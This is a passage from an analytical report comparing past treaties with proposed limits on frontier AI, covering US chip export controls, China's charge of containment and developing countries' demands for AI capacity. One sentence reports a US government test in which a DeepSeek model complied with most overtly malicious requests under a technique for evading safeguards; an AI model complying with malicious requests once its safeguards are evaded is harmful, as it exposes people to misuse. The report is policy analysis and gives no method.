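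The forecast was, if anything, too cautious, since China alone overtook the United States in annual emissions in about 2006. The fear of losing industry was reasonable for steel or chemicals, which companies can make elsewhere, but less so for power stations and cars. Developing countries had a good answer on fairness, because a freeze would have preserved existing differences in emissions per person. In 1997 the average American emitted about 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against less than 3 for the average Chinese person and about 1 for the average Indian.

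The Senate, however, had asked for commitments to "limit or reduce" emissions, not for a freeze, so a cap that let Chinese emissions grow for some years might have satisfied it. According to *Senate Report 105-54*, the American proposals included "graduation requirements" for developing countries. Graduation means that a country takes on obligations as it grows richer, which resembles Article 5. But developing countries would not accept new commitments at Kyoto, even voluntary ones.

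The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, by 2008–2012. It set no limits for China or India. President Clinton signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

Benedick (2005), by the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, recalls that the Senate had approved that treaty unanimously, although it also favoured developing countries. The main difference from Kyoto is that the ozone treaty gave them a ten-year delay, during which the ceiling of 0.3 kilograms applied. Its trade restrictions also made moving production to a country outside the treaty less attractive to companies. Kyoto's negotiators expected to agree on further rounds of cuts, but the text set no date for China's obligations to begin, and a company could move to China and still be in a country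 that belonged to the treaty.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute by letting each state write its own pledge. States must submit pledges and report on them, but the agreement does not legally oblige them to meet their targets. China said its emissions would peak around 2030, and India promised to emit less for each unit of economic output, so both could keep growing, and nobody assigned them an inferior quota. President Obama could also join without a Senate vote. But nothing in the agreement ensures that the pledges add up to a safe total, and a government that dislikes its predecessor's pledge can leave, as the United States has done twice.

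### Peaceful technology in the weapons conventions

The treaties that ban biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) give no class of members special privileges, so developing countries worried instead about trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. A fermenter that grows vaccine can also grow anthrax, and one ingredient of mustard gas is also used in ink.

In Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, members promise "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar promise, and adds that members should not keep restrictions on one another that are incompatible with the treaty and hold back peaceful trade and development in chemistry.

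Exporters kept their restrictions anyway. In 1985, after Iraq had used imported materials to make chemical weapons for its war against Iran, a group of mostly Western governments, which became known as the Australia Group, began to coordinate their export licences. Many developing countries call the group a discriminatory club that denies the conventions' members what the conventions promise. Iran, whose soldiers were attacked with Iraq's weapons, is one of the group's most persistent critics.

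Members of the group reply that the conventions also forbid them to help anyone make the weapons, and that they must license exports to keep that promise. Their case is stronger for biology, because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while it was a member. Exporters have less reason to distrust a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, if that member has passed its inspections. The dispute has also made it harder to agree on better inspections. The United States rejected a draft inspection system for biological weapons in 2001 partly because it thought the draft would weaken export controls.

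### Why ozone was easier than AI

The cases differ in what it cost to comply, whether substitutes existed, and whether the limited technology gave its owner military power.

| Limited technology | Cost of compliance | Substitutes | Military value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Low | Available or in development for most uses | Slight |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | High | Few cheap ones in 1997, many more by 2015 | Indirect, through industry |
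| Chemical and biological weapons | Low for states without stockpiles | Other weapons | Direct |
| Frontier AI | Possibly high | Weaker models, for many civilian uses | Potentially large |

Cost explains much of the difference between ozone and climate. The American share of the first ozone fund was about $13 million a year. In 2009 rich countries promised developing ones $100 billion a year for climate projects by 2020, nearly 2,000 times the whole ozone fund's first annual budget. By the OECD's count, they reached that figure two years late.

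Substitutes mattered because they let poor countries keep the benefits of CFCs, such as refrigeration. Some uses were harder to replace, and Patten mentioned aircraft fire extinguishers, which used related chemicals called halons. But companies expected to make money from the replacements, which gave them a reason to support the treaty.

Many civilian uses of AI could pass the same test. A hospital may not need the most capable model, and a fund could pay for a weaker one. Military power is different because it depends on what a rival has. Money does not make up for a weaker position if a government thinks it might lose a war. Egypt says it has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention because Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and more trade in chemicals would not remove that objection.

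AI's military value also makes the leading state less willing to pay. The United States lost no military advantage when Chinese factories learned to make new refrigerants. If it supplied compute for Chinese hospitals, Chinese developers might use the same chips to train frontier models. The Australia Group controls exports of fermenters and chemicals because they too can be diverted from civilian to military use.

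Extra time is also harder to offer for AI. A ten-year delay on CFC limits let poor countries buy more refrigerators, which threatened nobody. If China is about seven months behind in AI, as Finke assumes, a delay of even one year would let it overtake an American industry that had stopped advancing. A common ceiling would prevent that, much as the limit of 0.3 kilograms did for CFCs, but the United States would still lose its lead.

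## US chip controls and China's charge of containment, 2018 to 2026

The United States has restricted sales of the chips and machines that China needs to build AI, whereas rich countries helped China replace its CFCs. The restrictions began years before Anthropic's chief executive called for a worldwide slowdown in September 2026, and many in China treat them as evidence that such proposals are meant to contain China.

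### From Huawei to the first chip thresholds

In April 2018 the first Trump administration barred American companies from selling parts to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had violated sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE almost collapsed before Trump lifted the ban that summer.

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, a much larger telecoms company, on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Huawei could still design chips and pay TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. In 2020 the department blocked this by extending its rules to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment or software. The US could now forbid a Taiwanese factory from filling a Chinese order. Chinese officials call this kind of control "long-arm jurisdiction". The administration also persuaded the Dutch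 government not to let ASML, the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, sell them to China. These machines print the finest circuits on chips.

These measures concerned particular companies and machines. On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration issued rules for the whole of China. A chip now needed an export licence, which officials would normally refuse, if it reached two thresholds at once:

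1. Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This figure is the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
2. It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

Connection speed mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow connections leave the chips idle. The rules also restricted chipmaking equipment and stopped Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

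The A100, a chip by the American company Nvidia, only just met both thresholds. It could carry out 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992, and its connection speed was exactly 600. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a legal alternative, the A800, which had the same processor but slower connections. It later offered the H800, a similar and also legal version of its H100 chip. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

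A year after the first rules, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, dropped the test of connection speed, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. It added a test of performance density, meaning processing performance divided by chip area, so that manufacturers could not get around the rules by replacing one large chip with several small ones. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the revision exempted some chips for consumer products but required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, even when they operated elsewhere.

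Nvidia then designed the H20, whose performance of 2,368 was just below the new lower threshold of 2,400. In December 2024 the bureau extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips use.

The table gives Nvidia's published specifications.

| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Legal until late 2023 |
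| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Legal until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Legal until April 2025, later allowed with a licence |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Possible with a licence from January 2026 |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Above the January 2026 limit |

### Country tiers and reversals

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended export licensing to the whole world. The United States and eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. About 120 other countries, including India, Brazil and Poland, were each capped at the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100 chips up to 2027, although companies that met security conditions could exceed the cap. China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect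 refusals. The framework also restricted exports of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most powerful closed models. It ranked states somewhat as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, but the United States drew up the ranking alone.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. CNAS's *How the United States Can Win the Global Tech Race* (2025) quotes David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, complaining that the framework restricted the spread of American technology "all over the world". Sacks wanted American companies to sell more chips to countries other than China, so the decision was not a concession to Beijing.

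Policy towards China itself changed several times. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, which developers use mainly to run trained models. It allowed them again in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of the revenue from them. Chinese regulators, however, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it.

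In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets and many electronic parts. After Trump and Xi agreed on a truce, the bureau suspended its ownership rule for a year from 10 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. A chip qualified if its processing performance was under 21,000, more than four times the 2022 threshold, and its memory bandwidth was under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The US government would take a quarter of the proceeds, according to Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X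 Exports to China*. Exporters could send China no more than half the volume of a product that they sold in the United States. This 2:1 ratio is slightly harsher than the 5:3 naval ratio Japan accepted in 1922, although it applies only to China's imports and places no limit on the United States.

### Data centres abroad

Chinese companies could also get compute by renting restricted chips in other countries, because American law regulated the sale of chips but not their use over the internet. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trained their main models this way in Southeast Asia.

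The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access to GPUs in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Compute is significant when the chips' combined processing performance exceeds 12 million. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Operators that already serve such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or risk losing future supplies. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licences, unless the buyer is an American company.

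The threshold of twelve million is equivalent to about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have exceeded it nearly three times over, but the largest American data centres have hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule therefore affects many Chinese customers who are far from the frontier.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as preventing companies from circumventing existing restrictions. That description is accurate, since renting a chip in Malaysia gives a developer much the same benefit as owning one in Shenzhen. But it is incomplete, because the licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, and a Chinese company designing medicines needs the same permission as one designing drones.

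### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the October 2022 export controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead. He said it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*).

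The thresholds fit this statement well. On a sliding scale, the permitted level rises as American chips improve. The limit instead stayed at 4,800, so the performance gap between the chips Americans could buy and those China could buy widened as American chips improved. Nvidia's H100, new in 2022, had 3.3 times the performance the limit allowed, and its B200, announced in 2024, had 7.5 times.

Officials nevertheless described the controls as narrow. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (2023), Sullivan called them tailored measures on "a narrow slice of technology", aimed at a few countries intent on challenging the United States militarily, and denied that they were a technology blockade. He described the policy as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a small number of products. He still called the yard small in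 October 2024, according to *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (Medill on the Hill, 2024).

In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), an interviewer put the two statements to Sullivan, who answered that China could still buy many kinds of chip for gaming, electronics and other commercial purposes. He said the government had singled out a small number of chips because compute was central to AI, and a lead in compute would help the United States "sustain and extend a lead" in AI, particularly for national security.

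This reconciles the statements, but only by separating the products the controls cover from their purpose. The list of products is fairly short, but the purpose, a lasting lead in AI, is much broader than keeping chips out of Chinese weapons because AI has so many civilian uses. Sullivan (2026) writes in *The Tech High Ground* that a sustainable lead in AI would speed up progress in virtually every other domain of science and military power. If so, a state without enough compute also falls behind in medicine and manufacturing, even if nobody in Washington intends that.

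### China's case

Within a day of the October 2022 rules, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. That December, China filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization. The United States replied that the WTO was not the right place to settle national security questions.

Xi made the broader accusation himself on 6 March 2023, telling delegates to a political conference in Beijing that Western countries led by the United States had carried out "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China". He said this had brought unprecedented challenges to China's development (RTHK 2023, quoting China's state news agency). The accusation covers much more than chips, since Beijing also objected to tariffs and to American alliances in Asia. It also had a domestic purpose. Bangkok Post's *Xi decries US-led 'suppression'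 of China* notes that Xi was urging private companies to innovate and become more self-reliant, and foreign hostility gave him a good reason to offer them.

The Global AI Governance Initiative is the more useful text for understanding China's position on limits. Xi announced it on 18 October 2023, one day after the United States released its revised chip rules. The Chinese government had presumably written most of it by then, so it is better read as a response to the first year of controls than to the revised rules. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and objects to disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

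In the same document, China calls for humans to keep control of AI, for testing based on levels of risk, and for discussions at the United Nations about an international institution to govern AI. It was therefore already asking for some common rules when it condemned the controls, and its objection was to a rule that one state wrote and applied to another.

The ministries made similar objections to the remote-access rule of November 2026. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, called it "typical economic coercion" and said the United States was unjustifiably suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said Washington had stretched the idea of national security and interfered in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions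 on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) adds that the ministry threatened countermeasures but asked to settle the dispute through consultation.

China's own export restrictions weaken its principled objection to US chip controls. It has restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, and later of rare earths. Beijing can say it was retaliating, and the United States did restrict chips first. But China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes unilateral coercive measures without making an exception for retaliation.

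### The case for a large lead

The argument for the controls begins with military power. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) reported that China's armed forces were already buying commercial Chinese models, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic expects future models to find weaknesses in computer systems and speed up weapons research. It also fears that the Chinese government would use them for surveillance and repression on a scale that human police could not manage.

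The paper describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, the United States has gained a lead of 12 to 24 months by cutting China off from smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation (training models on the outputs of American ones). In the other, the United States has done little, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

Anthropic gives two reasons why the larger gap would make AI safer. Developers in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also considers American developers more careful. Its paper cites a finding that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for evading safeguards,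 compared with 8 percent for American models.

The other reason is bargaining power. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will go best when the United States has a large advantage, which would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance. Sullivan similarly claims that greater technological capacity will help the United States secure agreements on managing risks. A plausible mechanism is that a state that expects to fall further behind has a reason to accept a limit early, before the leading state can demand more.

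Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy because cheaper Chinese models compete with its own, though its view of safety could still be correct.

### Replies from the critics

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He questions the short deadline, recalling that Amodei had expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027 and that people in the field had always said it was two years away. He also argues that states take a long time to use new technology. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

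The joke about deadlines has become less convincing as AI has improved. Anthropic says early access to its Mythos Preview model let Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding's point about adoption is harder to dismiss, because an army with a better model still has to reorganise to use it.

The value of the controls depends partly on how soon the important effects of AI arrive. If they arrive within two years, a temporary lead in compute could be decisive, and China's better chips in 2035 would hardly matter. If they take a decade or more, the controls might only push China to build an independent chip industry that Washington can no longer influence.

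Ding is also unconvinced that a large American lead makes AI safer. He cites a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which, when teams know only their own capability, adding competitors can raise or lower the danger, depending on how much capability matters. In a footnote, he says that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China. He allows that the controls may be worth it, but thinks Anthropic should have acknowledged this drawback.

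The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that American policy has blocked an international safety regime and that such a regime cannot work without China. It says that the companies developing China's best models are civilian, with few or no military links, and that no military-linked company would send sensitive data to a foreign data centre. The claim about data seems reasonable, but the military concern remains, because a civilian company can train a model in Malaysia and release it, and the Chinese army can then run it at home on its own data.

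### What the controls have done

The controls have had a clearer effect on Chinese compute than on Chinese models. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Such estimates vary widely. Five months earlier, Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, told a Senate committee that the best American chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that American companies probably made a hundred times as many. Multiplied together, those figures imply a gap in compute production of about 400 to 1, compared with 25 to 1 for the 4 percent estimate. The figures cover different years and sets of companies, but both gaps are very large.

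In April 2026, Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that China's best models were only several months or more behind those of the US. He thinks Chinese developers kept up through some combination of more efficient methods, smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. The more efficient methods include designs that use only part of a model for each piece of text. In one large smuggling case, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The November 2026 rule may make a difference because it closes one of the routes Chan listed.

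Nobody can measure how much further along China would be in AI without the controls. Executives at Chinese AI companies have named a shortage of compute as one of their main problems, and they have less reason to exaggerate the effect of the controls than American officials do. But Chinese developers have much less money than American ones, so unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would not have given them equal compute.

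The effect on China's chip industry is clearer. Before 2023 Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips, but in 2025 Chinese manufacturers had nearly 41 percent. Sullivan denies that the controls caused this shift, arguing that Beijing had already made chips a priority. Beijing's ambition does date from at least 2014, but Chan argues that the American measures greatly intensified its efforts. Chinese factories still struggle to make advanced chips without ASML's best machines, and Chan expects the controls to slow China for now but perhaps speed up its chip development later.

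### Is it containment?

American officials could have been trying to keep advanced AI from China's armed forces, to keep China behind in AI generally, or to hold back its whole economy.

The United States did have a military aim, and it explains more of the controls' breadth than Beijing admits. American officials cannot see whether a data centre in Shanghai is training a medical or a military model, so a government worried only about weapons might still ban sales of a chip to all Chinese buyers.

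But American statements fairly directly support the charge that the United States aimed to keep China behind in AI generally. Sullivan dropped the goal of a limited lead in favour of the largest possible one. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House before joining Anthropic, told the Senate that China knew it was behind in the areas that mattered most for AI, and that the main question for American policy was how to keep it that way "for as long as possible". Both men helped to make the policy and were explaining it in public.

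The evidence that Washington wants to hold back China's whole economy is weaker. Washington has left most trade alone, and a government set on stopping Chinese development would probably not have approved sales of the H200. But those sales also make the security argument look less principled, since giving the US Treasury a quarter of the price does not make the chip less useful to an army. Sullivan himself said that selling the H200 solved China's biggest problem in frontier AI and made no sense to him.

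China's charge of containment is largely right about AI but exaggerated about China's development as a whole. US policy has also been too erratic to reflect a single plan. Two administrations disagreed about which chips China may have, and one of them reversed its position within months. The Chinese government may see these changes as less important than the overall trend, since Chinese companies had fewer legal ways to get the best chips at the end of 2026 than in 2018.

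### How denial affects an offer of mutual limits

A government may propose an AI limit on both sides either to reduce the danger of AI or to preserve its own lead. China can tell little about the motive from the proposal alone, so it has to look at what else the proposer is doing.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials at first think Washington is equally likely to want mainly safety or mainly to stay ahead. A government that wanted to stay ahead would certainly keep its chip controls while proposing a mutual limit. If the officials think a government that wanted safety would do both only half the time, then seeing both should raise their estimate that Washington wants to stay ahead from 50 to 67 percent. If they think a safety-minded government would be just as certain to do both, because it feared China's army, their estimate should not change. In practice, Americans who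 support both policies regard them as two precautions against the same technology, while Chinese commentators regard them as parts of a single policy.

Chip controls give the United States leverage in a negotiation if it will relax them in exchange for something. Anthropic wants both this leverage and a lasting lead, but the United States would have to give up part of the lead to use the leverage. If Beijing believes that Washington will never relax the controls, it would not expect agreeing to an AI limit to get them relaxed. It also has a reason to wait if it expects its own chip industry to catch up.

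Verifying a limit on compute is a further problem, because inspectors would need to know where advanced chips are and how they are being used. The United States needs the same information to enforce its export controls. Some proposals would build the checks into the chips. In 2025 China accused Nvidia of hiding security flaws in the H20, and it would probably be just as suspicious of an American chip that reported its owner's activity under a treaty.

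The chip controls have not prevented every agreement between the United States and China. In November 2024, two years into the controls, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, on the day the remote-access rule took effect, and China still agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. But neither agreement required China to give up any capability. A limit on frontier AI would require that, and China would be accepting it from the government that had spent years restricting its access to chips.

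## Developing countries' demands for AI capacity, 2023 to 2026

The United States and China train frontier models, but most developing countries do not, so a freeze at the frontier would deny them little that they could have reached soon. In July 2026 a United Nations scientific panel reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The rest of the world, including Europe and Japan, has the remaining 10 percent or so.

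Two networks of civil society groups from developing countries estimate that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90 percent of AI data centre capacity, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Third World Network cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that American chatbots received about 93 percent of visits to the main chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese ones about 6 percent.

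Many governments also lack the staff and plans to deal with AI. In a report on how to pay for capacity-building (help with skills, computing power, data and institutions), the UN Secretary-General noted that 59 percent of member states, and 84 percent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024 (UN, 2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" states, with unreliable electricity, hardly any specialists and few usable data sets, to states that train their own large models.

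Developing countries have also had little part in writing the rules. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a UN advisory body's September 2024 report, examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN. It found that seven countries were party to all of them and 118, mostly in the Global South, were party to none. Only the seven G7 members could have been party to all of them, because the sample included a statement by G7 ministers. The second figure is more serious, since 118 is about three fifths of the UN's membership. However, the sample left out the General Assembly's resolutions on AI, on which all those countries had a vote.

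### Resolutions and declarations, 2024 to 2026

The United States led the first of these UN General Assembly resolutions, in March 2024. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, counts more than 120 co-sponsors. The resolution's title refers to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. The Assembly asked states to protect human rights at every stage of an AI system's life and encouraged them to help developing countries get access to AI.

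China led the second General Assembly resolution on AI, in July 2024, whose main subject was capacity-building. It also called for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, which a reader in Beijing could take as criticism of American chip controls, but the United States still supported it. The Assembly adopted both resolutions by consensus. Neither is binding or covers military AI.

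In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, and asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, according to the UN's page on *Objective 5.9*. No country accepted a duty to pay, whereas industrialised countries had accepted a duty to pay into the ozone fund in 1990.

In April 2025, the Global AI Summit on Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund to build AI industries across the continent. In July, the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and several newer members) called for global governance centred on the UN. According to Agência Brasil (2025), they also wanted a balance in intellectual property that would "promote international technology transfer".

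In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq spoke at the adoption for the Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries that usually negotiates together with China. The group's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) thanked the diplomats who had led a "complex and evolving negotiation process".

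India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in its series to be held in a developing country. There, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. He warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out" of the AI age (UN News, 2026). The fund would pay for basic skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems, according to the UN's text of his speech.

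The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Uruguay, speaking for the G77, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The South Centre, a policy institute that developing countries run jointly, opens its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) in almost the same words. It also fears that these countries will come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

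Ten days later, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed the organization a year earlier while warning of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the aim is for AI to develop in "a beneficial, safe and fair direction".

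### What they want and what they have received

In these texts, developing countries demand money, access to the technology, a seat in the forums where states make the rules, and freedom from restrictions on trade in technology.

Access has improved most where developers published their models. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion in July 2026 in which some AI policy specialists thought that China had done more for other countries' capacity through open-source models than through diplomatic commitments. A government can adapt a published model to local languages without asking the developer's permission, but it still needs computers to run the model.

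Some developing countries are pooling their resources. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a Brazilian plan that supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African "AI factory" initiative that develops models in African languages and charges for its services in local currencies. Local-currency pricing helps because a university that buys foreign cloud services in dollars pays more whenever its own currency falls.

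President Xi said that China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Divided evenly among the G77 countries, that is between seven and eight places per country per year. The G77 had asked in Geneva for capacity-building to go "beyond isolated training activities" and strengthen universities, research centres and regulators.

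Funding has been slower to arrive. In July 2025 the Secretary-General proposed starting the Global Fund with $1 billion to $3 billion, which he thought could move a group of the weakest countries up one tier in two to four years. The four American technology giants whose 2026 spending plans came to $650 billion would spend $3 billion in less than two days. The ozone fund had paid out close to $3 billion by 2021, but rich countries were obliged to pay into it.

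The Secretary-General's ideas for raising the money show how hard that is without such an obligation. One idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion at the higher rate would require $6 trillion in transactions, roughly the world's annual online retail sales. At the lower rate, it would require $30 trillion.

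The fund still seems to be a proposal. In April 2026 the G77 complained in its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) that the draft plan for the Geneva meeting did not mention the fund. In September the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo endorsed a "proposed" one.

The sums announced for Africa are larger. The Secretary-General's report cites the $60 billion fund but adds that several recent announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from. Even if the fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing from the programmes announced so far. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched a separate scheme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, in February 2026. Their staff met in Abidjan that October to move it "from launch to delivery", according to UNDP (2026). *AfDB and UNDP Move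 AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the scheme will start in five countries.

Of developing countries' demands, the one for a seat in AI governance talks has advanced furthest. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Geneva meeting, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. But attending costs money, and the G77 asked the organisers for travel support and interpretation. It also asked them not to hold sessions at the same time, because many of its delegations are small.

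It is also unclear how much influence the seat gives developing countries. The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, in May 2027, and the scientific panel has a three-year term. Chatham House points out that the process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. The United States, the forum's most powerful member, does not want it to make decisions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2026 that discussion of AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

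Developing countries have gained least on restrictions. The G77 asks for technology transfer "on concessional and preferential terms" and wants the UN to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' access to AI. Companies own most of the technology, which makes it hard for governments to promise to transfer it, as it did with substitutes for CFCs. The largest relief came in 2025, when the United States dropped its planned worldwide caps on chip sales, but its remote-access rule of November 2026 brought new licence requirements for several developing countries, including Indonesia and Brazil.

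### Is capacity a condition for accepting limits?

A government that wants both help with AI and limits on AI may still accept the limits if no help comes. Readers have to check the wording of its demands to see whether it links the two.

The G77 comes closest to setting a general condition. In New York in May 2026, Uruguay said on its behalf that talks about overseeing AI and holding its makers to account "can only be meaningful if accompanied by" practical steps to narrow technological divides. This condition applies to the talks, and Uruguay did not threaten to reject anything. In Geneva two months later, the G77 accepted transparency, accountability and human oversight as essential, and said these principles "must be accompanied by concrete support" so that all countries could implement them.

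The Geneva version is easier to defend, because a ministry with no AI specialists cannot inspect a model, whatever agreements it has signed. The G77 had made the same point in May about technical standards, which it did not want others to impose on countries that "may lack the capacity to implement" them. On this reading, countries need help to comply with the rules, rather than as a reward for agreeing to them, so even someone who wanted strict AI rules everywhere would have to fund it.

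These statements were about AI governance in general. The UN meetings of September 2026 are better evidence on frontier AI, because calls to slow it down were in the news at the time. The table is based on *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

| Government | On rules and limits | On access and capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Takes calls to pace frontier AI seriously | Slowing AI must not let a few countries or companies control access |
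| DR Congo | Supports the UN Dialogue | Wants a capacity-building fund; connects AI infrastructure to its minerals |
| South Africa | Africa must help shape the rules | Wants to process minerals and develop technology at home |
| Barbados | Every state should have had a chance to shape the rules | – |
| Bangladesh | – | Wants technology transfer, skills and affordable access |
| India | Each nation may develop its own models | Offers AI partnerships to the Global South |
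| Nigeria | Rejects "paranoia" about AI | Stresses uses in health, farming and education |
| Türkiye | Wants a UN convention on AI | – |
| Argentina | Opposes regulating in advance | Offers companies tax incentives and limited liability |

Of these nine governments, only Pakistan explicitly linked slowing frontier AI development to access. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He also called for human control over AI and supported the China-led cooperation initiative, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

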